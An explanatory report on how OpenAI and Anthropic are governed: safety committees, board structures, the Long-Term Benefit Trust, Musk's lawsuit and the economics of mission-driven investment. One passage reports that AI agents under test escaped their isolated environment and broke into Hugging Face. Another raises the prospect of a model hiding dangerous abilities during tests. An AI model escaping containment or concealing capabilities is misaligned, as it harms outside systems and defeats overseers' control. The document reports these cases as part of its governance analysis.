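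The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, checks these decisions. OpenAI agreed to give it, by contract, an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes to a model or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all the board's meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including any further information about safety.

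The attorneys general can enforce these promises, but they gained no veto of their own. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the office every quarter. Attorneys general also protect their own states' interests. The first promise in the California memorandum, to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, has no obvious connection with benefiting humanity.

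### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee has any effect came from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback from the company. Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath, and the delays suggest that the company doesn't always put money first. They suggest this only weakly, because his testimony left it unclear which models the committee held up, for how long and at what cost. If a delay lost the company only a few days of sales, it had little reason to push back.

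In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened before any decision to release the models, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee's remit also covers how the company develops models, but Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security requirements. The pause probably cost a substantial amount of money, though it is unclear whether the committee played any part in it.

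The committee may be too small for this work. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, and it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to, but it fits poorly with the nonprofit's power to stop the company from releasing a model.

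Critics object most often to the overlap between the two boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, nine of the eleven people deciding would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, among them Taylor, whose company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Sharing directors does let the Foundation see the business from the inside, and the directors of 2023 complained of being kept uninformed. But an observer such as Kolter can get the same information without taking on a second set of duties.

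Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline the attorneys general had set for filling that seat. He helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify. He also joined the safety committee. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen him, but he is one member of a board on which most directors also have duties to the company.

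A year after the agreement, another group of critics issued an *OpenAI Report Card*. They found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. They were harsher on safety, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams over about two years. They also pointed to Altman's personal stakes, worth over $2 billion, in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The charge about the mission statement is open to dispute. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, rated the company compliant on keeping its mission because it found no change since the restructuring.

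Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against 20 commitments in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nobody outside had any evidence either way. For example, the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. It suspected breaches of three commitments: to consider only the mission on safety, to provide the Foundation with staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

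OpenAI's annual report on its mission was supposed to provide some of this evidence. The California memorandum requires a fully public report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. In early December, there was no public sign of it.

The committee also depends on employees to tell it about problems. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information or sharing it with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and warned that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, but it did not. In November, the company announced in *Our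 first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside. These assessors might give the committee some of the expertise it lacks, if it can see their findings.

On this record, Lévesque's conclusion looks too strong for individual releases, since the Foundation's committee has delayed some of them, but it fits the company's structure better. OpenAI changed the charity's position in 2019 and again in 2025, both times to get capital it needed. It may do so again for its stock market listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment power and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

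### The Foundation's grants

The Foundation also gives money away, which it can do more freely because a grant doesn't require the company to give up a sale. Its programmes cover life sciences, society's resilience to AI, and support for charities and communities. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the resilience work. Recent announcements on the Foundation's website cover public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers.

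The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and that month it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is a lot for a new charity, but it is about 0.5% of the Foundation's wealth. US law makes private foundations pay out roughly 5% a year, which would be close to $10 billion for a foundation this rich. Slow spending is defensible for a new charity with most of its wealth in one company's shares, but it is harder to defend when Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The Foundation's control depends on its Class N stock, so it could presumably sell some of its other shares to pay for grants and still appoint the board.

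Some grants may help the company more than the mission. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to be supporting it with company funds. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have contributed, the grant mainly saved its shareholders money.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had taken a charity's assets and built a business with them. He said he had given his $38 million on the condition that OpenAI share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. If so, the gifts might have created a charitable trust, which would have required OpenAI to use the money for the agreed purpose. OpenAI answered that Musk had given the money without conditions. Its lawyers also argued that he had supported a for-profit arm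 and was suing to hurt a competitor of his own AI company.

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, indicated that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control if the donations had created a trust, but she considered that question open, Fortune (2025) reported. Before the trial she refused to dismiss the trust claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because he had given the money through an intermediary.

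The trial lasted three weeks and ended on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors decided only the first question on their form, whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims.

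So the court did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk had asked it to move up to $150 billion into the Foundation, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit structure. His lawyers announced an appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because the dispute over timing was one of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

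The time limit is a serious obstacle for any donor who wants to hold a charity to its purpose, because mission drift is gradual. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that the profit cap protected the public. By the time the business had outgrown the charity, a jury could find that he had foreseen this years earlier. There may be no point at which the harm is both clear enough to prove and recent enough to sue over.

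Few donors would bring such a suit. Any money Musk won on the trust claim would have gone to the charity, so an ordinary donor would have paid for years of litigation for no personal gain. Musk could afford it, but he also owned a rival AI company, which gave OpenAI an easy way to attack his motives. The attorneys general, who had donated nothing to OpenAI, got further than he did because they had undisputed authority to sue and the company wanted their consent before it restructured.

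A donor has the most power before handing over the money. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit. A contract could name the conditions, require the charity to report on them and let the donor reclaim the money if the charity broke them. Musk paid in instalments, but this gave him little leverage, since OpenAI turned to investors after he stopped. A donor can also ask for a board seat, as the charitable funder Open Philanthropy did with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Musk had a seat too but gave it up a year before OpenAI took its first investors.

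## A board mostly elected by an outside trust: Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and planned an outside check on its board from the start. That year, the documents for its first big funding round provided for a committee that would later elect some of the directors, so investors accepted the idea before putting in money. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust's only share in Anthropic lets it elect most of the board but gives it no claim on profits, whereas OpenAI's Foundation owns a large part of the company it controls.

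### Why people without a stake should choose the directors

Anthropic argued in 2023 that the law let its directors weigh the public interest but gave them little reason to. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. Both arrangements push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests, even at a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic's reasoning was based on externalities, the effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. Customers and workers can bargain with an AI developer over price, pay and risk, but someone whose hospital shuts down because a criminal used the developer's model has no contract with it. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than those of any earlier technology, and thought the law had not yet adapted to them. So it created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a group of five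 trustees with no financial interest in the company who would eventually have the power to elect and remove most of its directors. To keep their seats, those directors would have to satisfy trustees who cared about the company's mission.

Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and act only in rare, extreme situations. For example, they could make sure that managers tested future models for catastrophic risks, or protected them against theft by foreign governments, before trying to be first to market.

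Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can hold the trustees to account by enforcing the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. A court would presumably hold the trustees to the trust's purpose, which covers the public's interests as well as the investors', so nobody could sue merely to demand more profit. Even so, a big investor could sue the trustees for caring too little about returns, while members of the public could not sue if they thought the trustees were putting profit first.

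### Who elects whom

Since its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their rights.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
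| F (one share) | A holding company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote fills the other three board seats. Suppose a buyer spent about $1 trillion on every Class A share, including the founders' own, and nominated three candidates. Each would get 49.9% of the vote. The founders would use their single remaining share to cast the other 50.1% for three opposing candidates, and the buyer would win no seats. The trust would still fill the remaining four. Issuing more Class A shares would not help the buyer, because the founders' 50.1% is fixed.

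Most of the founders have to agree before they can use that majority. When they can't agree, Lichtenberg reports, the votes on their share are split in the same proportions as the public's, so ordinary shareholders decide the matter. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three founders remained, two of them could apparently direct 50.1% of the vote even after giving away almost all of their own stock.

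Anthropic's suppliers invested heavily without getting any ordinary votes. Seven companies bought the $26 billion of Class N stock that Anthropic sold privately alongside the public offering: Google, Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. Not all of this was new money, because the $2.5 billion AMD paid in November counts towards its earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips arrived and went into use. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, also supplies equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help pay the rent on that equipment.

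The suppliers' contracts set delivery milestones, conditions for financing and the consequences of unpaid rent. Zinner points out that these rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But they give suppliers a kind of influence that the share structure does not limit.

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the new owners would share the public's 49.9% of the votes, and the founders would lose no voting power.

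### What the trust can do

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to do anything. If they learned that the company was about to release a model with a dangerous flaw, they could raise it with the managers and with the four directors they had elected. If those directors would not act, the trustees could replace them, and the four new directors could outvote the other three to halt the release or dismiss the chief executive. The trustees therefore have a great deal of power, but it is slow to use, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can, at least on paper, halt a release itself.

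Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Whoever gives that approval could leave the trust with only three directors entirely of its own choosing, one short of a majority.

The trust's right to advance notice gives it some time to react. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong member, describes the charter in force shortly before the share sale. That charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and before a majority of its shares changed hands. An earlier version set the notice for such a share transfer at five calendar days. In that time the trustees could meet and object, but they would struggle to find and elect new directors.

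They can also ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the expense would clearly exceed the benefit.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. This is probably too simple, because the published descriptions of the charter mention notice and the election of directors, so in most cases the trustees would have to block decisions through the board.

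### How shareholders could override it

The designers also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right the first time. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

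The figure most often given for that majority, 85%, comes from an earlier charter, which AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes at length. Under that charter, from November 2025, changing the trust's rights would take either 85% of the general vote or the separate approval of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the preferred stock from the first big funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Either way, 75% of the board also had to agree. On a board of seven that means six directors, including at least three of the four elected by the trust.

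If the old 85% rule applied to today's votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%. The Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, so the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes. By a rough count they own a seventh of the Class A shares, so they would need about 65% of everyone else's. The rule counted all outstanding votes, so a small investor who didn't vote would in effect be siding with the trust. Outside shareholders could never reach 85% without the founders.

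The present rule may be quite different. The separate majorities cannot have survived in their old form, because they depended on classes of preferred stock that the new structure does not have. In the charter of September 2026, loops found no provision letting shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such provision must be in the trust's founding agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz then read the October prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Class E stock gives employees a vote on certain limited matters, and overruling the trust could be one of them. If so, the public's 49.9% may not count at all, and 70% would greatly overstate how much outside support the founders need.

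A rule like that would give Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used to bring Altman back in 2023. Employees who cared about the mission might refuse to weaken the trust. But they would probably also own stock, and the trust would be most likely to need protection when its caution was costing them money.

### The trust's record

The trust's most visible decisions are its board appointments. In early October 2026, the board included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, both chosen by the trust. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, appears to be its third choice, though this is inferred by elimination. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

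The trust has been slow to use its votes. According to AI Lab Watch, it was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but that director, the technology executive Jay Kreps, was not announced until May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by the stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so the trust lacked the working majority it was entitled to while the seat was empty. The board may never have split along those lines, but the trust exists for emergencies, and it took a considerable risk by leaving the seat open.

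On paper, the trust's position has improved. Some earlier charters required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, which were listed in a confidential agreement. On a board of five, 61% means four directors, so the three that the trust could elect could not have approved these matters on their own. By September 2026, the charter no longer included that rule.

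Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. Of those five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October. One seat was vacant, and the other three were held by Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

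Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new members by majority vote, but Morley and colleagues say they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They also have to give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, as an ordinary check on management. It exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust, which was also meant to check management, elects most of its board.

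The clearest test of the trustees' independence came in 2026, when one of them left to take a senior job at the company. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no equity in the company, which is meant to keep financial interest out of their judgment. But a trustee who might later want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would remove the doubt.

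Kahn writes that trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society, but he names no decision that they changed. The evidence for OpenAI's safety committee is better, since its chair testified under oath that it had formally asked for two delays. Private advice can affect decisions without the public knowing, and directors may behave differently because they know who can remove them. The trust may therefore have had influence despite the lack of an example, but outsiders can't verify it.

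### A governance body or a safety body

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support that view. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise, and the first five trustees included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. But none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety.

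This may matter less than it seems, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge their performance, and people who have run a central bank or a large health charity know something about that. Stubbs is also a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. But if Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a new model was hiding dangerous abilities during tests, the trustees would need someone to explain the dispute. Most of the people qualified to explain it work for Anthropic or its competitors.

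The second criticism is that the founders have too much power over a body that is supposed to be independent. A majority of them can fill three board seats, and if Mowshowitz is right, they need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. Anthropic declined to comment for the Reuters report. In its filing, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says the arrangements for changing the structure are meant to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is a reasonable case for this, because nobody can vote the trustees out and they lose no money if they choose badly, so a company with no way to correct them would be taking a big risk.

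Still, the defence relies on the founders staying committed to the mission. Anthropic argued in 2023 that people who run a company need incentives as well as good intentions. As long as the founders hold their share, the trust protects the mission well against outside investors but much less well against the founders.

Once the founders leave and their share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect three directors, and the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer might then need three annual elections to win three seats, and the trust would still fill the other four. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could become the most powerful people in the company's structure. The filing also provides for the trust losing its share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but those are hard to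 enforce unless a body like the trust elects the directors.

### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

A month before the share sale, Anthropic announced a separate plan to give away part of its value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a Public Benefit Fund that starts with 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by 50%, starting from a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the board approved every addition, the fund would hold 7% when the company was worth $2.25 trillion and 9% when it was worth about $3.4 trillion.

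The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic says it might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who have lost their jobs to AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so it has the final say over this money unless it binds itself to let someone else decide. It chose this structure over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support. The trust has no direct role in the fund, although it elects most of Anthropic's board.

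A private foundation with $70 billion would have to pay out roughly $3.5 billion a year, and a state attorney general could step in if it misused its assets. A drawback of this structure is that neither safeguard would normally apply to a company's subsidiary. Anthropic also still indirectly owns the shares until the fund gives them away.

The founders' pledges involve more money. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, so giving away 80% would come to about $16 billion each and $110 billion for all seven. Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80% of the founders' total wealth, but this makes little difference because most of that wealth is Anthropic stock. The pledges are personal, so the founders presumably choose the recipients and the timing. EconoTimes reports that earlier pledges and the fund together commit roughly 20% of the company's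 shares to public benefit. The founders' pledges and the fund account for about 13 percentage points of that.

Founders usually lose votes when they give away stock, but Anthropic's founders will keep their majority because it comes from a share with no economic value. A charity that received and kept their Class A shares would get some votes, but only within the 49.9% that cannot outvote the founders.

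## The case for mission-driven investors, and what their money can buy

Anthropic's founders kept their majority in a share that they can't sell piece by piece. Philanthropists and ethical funds have no such share, so they can only use their money to influence AI. They can invest in a developer and ask for a say in return, refuse to invest, or pay someone else to build a different kind of AI.

Supporters of investing argue that a few companies will build the most capable AI whether or not charities approve, so people worried about its dangers should have some influence over how it is built. Opponents reply that the money speeds up a dangerous technology, and that a respected charity's name makes the developer look safer than it is. Those who would fund an alternative doubt that a minority investor can change much either way. Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen if the mission-driven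 investor stayed away, especially whether someone else would supply the same money and ask for less.

### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named the two main responses exit and voice. Exit means selling the shares or refusing to buy them, and voice means keeping them and trying to change the company, mainly by voting. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a mathematical model of companies that pollute.

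In the model, a dirty company does harm *h* to the world and can avoid it by paying a cost *d*. Everyone knows both figures. Investors own small slices of many companies and give some weight, λ, to the welfare of other people. Someone with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 if strangers gained more than $100. Shareholders hold a binding vote on whether the company cleans up. An investor who owns a fraction *s* of it will vote to clean up if

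λ × (*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*) > *s* × *d*

The left side is the benefit to everybody else, minus the cost to other shareholders, and the right side is the investor's own loss. When *s* is tiny, the right side is close to zero. So if cleaning up does more good than it costs, anyone who cares even slightly about other people will vote for it.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic waste product for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. A later study put the cost of the pollution to society at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have voted for it only if they valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about one cent. The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family had any part in the decision. Burning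 the waste would have cost a saver with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market 19 cents. The large shareholder therefore had the stronger reason to pollute, even though large shareholders usually get credit for keeping managers honest.

Exit works less well than voting in the model. When some investors sell, others who don't care about pollution buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall in price. Divesting also costs the seller some return, so only the most concerned investors do it. With DuPont's figures, nobody divests unless some investors have a λ of about 0.04 or more, whereas voting works as long as a majority have a λ above zero. The ranking changes if most investors are purely selfish, because they would vote down the clean-up, while divestment by the minority might still achieve a little.

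Two of these assumptions fit frontier AI badly. One is that small, diversified shareholders decide the vote. Founders decide it at most of the leading developers, and their position is closer to the Bronfmans'. Anthropic's seven founders own roughly 9% of the company, so a safety measure that reduced its value by $10 billion would cost them about $900 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken their financial motive to oppose such a measure, though the charities they favour would then bear most of the loss.

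The other assumption is that everyone knows how large the harm is, but there is no agreed figure for the harm of releasing a model a month too early. A saver who cares a great deal about strangers may still vote against a safety measure because she thinks the danger is exaggerated. In AI, disagreement about the facts may do as much as selfishness to defeat a proposal.

### What divestment costs the company

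Divestment can hurt a company by lowering its share price, which raises the return it has to offer new investors. That return is its cost of capital, and if it rises far enough, some projects are no longer worth doing. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) ask how much divestment raises the cost of capital.

Their answer depends mostly on four numbers, which Berk and van Binsbergen multiply together:

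extra cost of capital ≈ *M* × *V* × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

*M* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rather than safe assets, historically about 6% a year. *V* is the fraction of the stock market that ethical investors shun, estimated at 27%, and γ is the fraction of money that ethical investors control, about 2%. ρ measures how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market, where 1 means perfectly. It is about 0.93, so other investors can swap other shares for the shunned ones at little risk and need only a small discount to do it.

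Multiplying the first two numbers gives 6% × 27% = 1.62%. Multiplying that by 0.02/0.98 gives about 0.033%, and multiplying again by 1 − 0.93², which is 0.135, gives roughly 0.0044%, or 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised from the public in November 2026, this would be about $4 million a year.

The 2% is open to challenge, since industry groups that promote ethical investing have put the figure as high as 33%. That would raise the result to 10.6 basis points, or about $97 million a year on Anthropic's sum. *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, an interview-based article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports a result of 8 basis points using the trade group's estimate, which is still too little to affect what companies invest in. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that ethical investors would need more than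 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices rose by about 0.25% when companies joined a well-known index of ethical shares, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The calculation applies to a large public market with many willing buyers. The founders of a young private company may know only a dozen people who would back it, so one refusal could matter much more. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review that found that divestment had little lasting effect on public share prices but some effect on other kinds of asset. Even so, the LessWrong commenter who turned down Anthropic did not stop it from finding other investors.

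Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors should instead either fund worthwhile projects that would lose money, since nobody else will, or buy shares in companies they dislike and use the votes. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, described the second option as buying "dirty" stocks and then pressing managers to change.

### When an ethical fund makes a difference

Even buying into a company can fail to change what it does. Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, model an entrepreneur who needs outside money and can choose a dirty production method or a cleaner, more expensive one. Profit-seeking investors have unlimited money and don't care which method the entrepreneur chooses. There is also one ethical fund, and whether it changes the entrepreneur's choice depends on the fund's instructions.

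If a mission-driven fund looks only at the harm done by companies it owns, it buys companies that would have been clean anyway. Its portfolio looks good and earns a normal return, but its money prevents no harm. To have an effect, the fund must count the harm that would have occurred without its money and accept a lower return to prevent it.

Suppose a developer can release a model after brief tests and make its investors $100 million, or test it thoroughly and make them $70 million. Ordinary investors will finance the first plan. An ethical fund could make the second plan equally attractive by giving up $30 million, and it should do so if it values the harm avoided at more than that. The fund's money would do no good at a second developer that was going to test thoroughly anyway. So a careless company can be a better investment for an ethical fund than a careful one, if the money changes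 the careless company's behaviour.

Oehmke and Opp show that a company could carry out such a deal by issuing two classes of shares. The ethical fund pays extra for the class that controls the choice of technology, and profit-seeking investors buy the other class at a fair price, so the fund needs to cover only part of the cost. Frontier developers already separate votes from profits, so the legal tools exist, but so far founders and mission bodies have kept the controlling shares rather than offering them to ethical funds at a premium.

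The model also implies that if a clean company can't raise enough money to grow, the best use of ethical money is to help it grow, and that this works better when profit-seeking investors put in money too. That may encourage people who fund careful AI developers, but the model assumes that more clean production is good for society. Someone who thinks that even a careful developer speeds up the race would reject that assumption, and much of the disagreement over funding OpenAI and Anthropic is about whether it holds.

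An ethical fund of this kind may struggle to find investors, because each person would rather let others give up the returns. Oehmke and Opp see this as a reason for state-owned funds, though they note that many people accept lower returns for the satisfaction of doing their part.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the funder got no equity, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

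Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money. It expected transformative AI to come from a few organisations, with OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates, and wanted to be close to one of them. In a forecast that has held up well, it reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI could have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

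Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant's main value to OpenAI was as an endorsement. By his count, it was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, yet too small to matter much to OpenAI, so the funder was lending its reputation to a company it was supposed to watch. The money probably mattered more than he thought, since Musk gave only $38 million over several years. His point about reputation is more convincing, because a charity that vouches for a developer can't easily criticize it in public later, and researchers who trust the charity may go to work for the developer.

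Karnofsky's share of the board's votes shrank. He was one of four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018 and, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, one of eight by the end of 2020. During those years OpenAI set up its capped-profit company and took its first money from Microsoft. He resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Four years earlier, the grant announcement had disclosed that he was engaged to her and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021 and lost her seat after the failed removal of Altman in 2023.

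In Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a podcast interview recorded before that crisis, Karnofsky defended the grant. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also said the grant had bought a part in OpenAI's early decisions as well as supporting its work. He did not name a decision he had changed. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask about such decisions in its reviews, so the lack of a public example counts somewhat against the grant, although outsiders often cannot see a director's influence.

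The board seat was cheap. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, $30 million would buy about 0.0035% of the company and no influence. A philanthropist who wants a say has to put money in early, when it is least clear which developer will matter. It also helps if the seat belongs to the institution, with the right to choose the next director, so that its influence doesn't end because of one director's marriage or career.

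### Tallinn and FTX at Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and was later a major donor to research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The round's documents provided for the future Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the founders also wanted an outside check, so it's unclear how much credit investors deserve for it.

The round also gave its investors a small part in protecting the trust. More than four years later, their stock still gave them a say in one of the two ways to change the trust's rights, but they lost that say in the reorganisation for the 2026 share sale.

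Tallinn seems to have had little influence over Anthropic's pace. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but Anthropic did not pause. After the crisis at OpenAI that November, he told the news site Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes of this sort working as intended, although his own money had helped to launch one.

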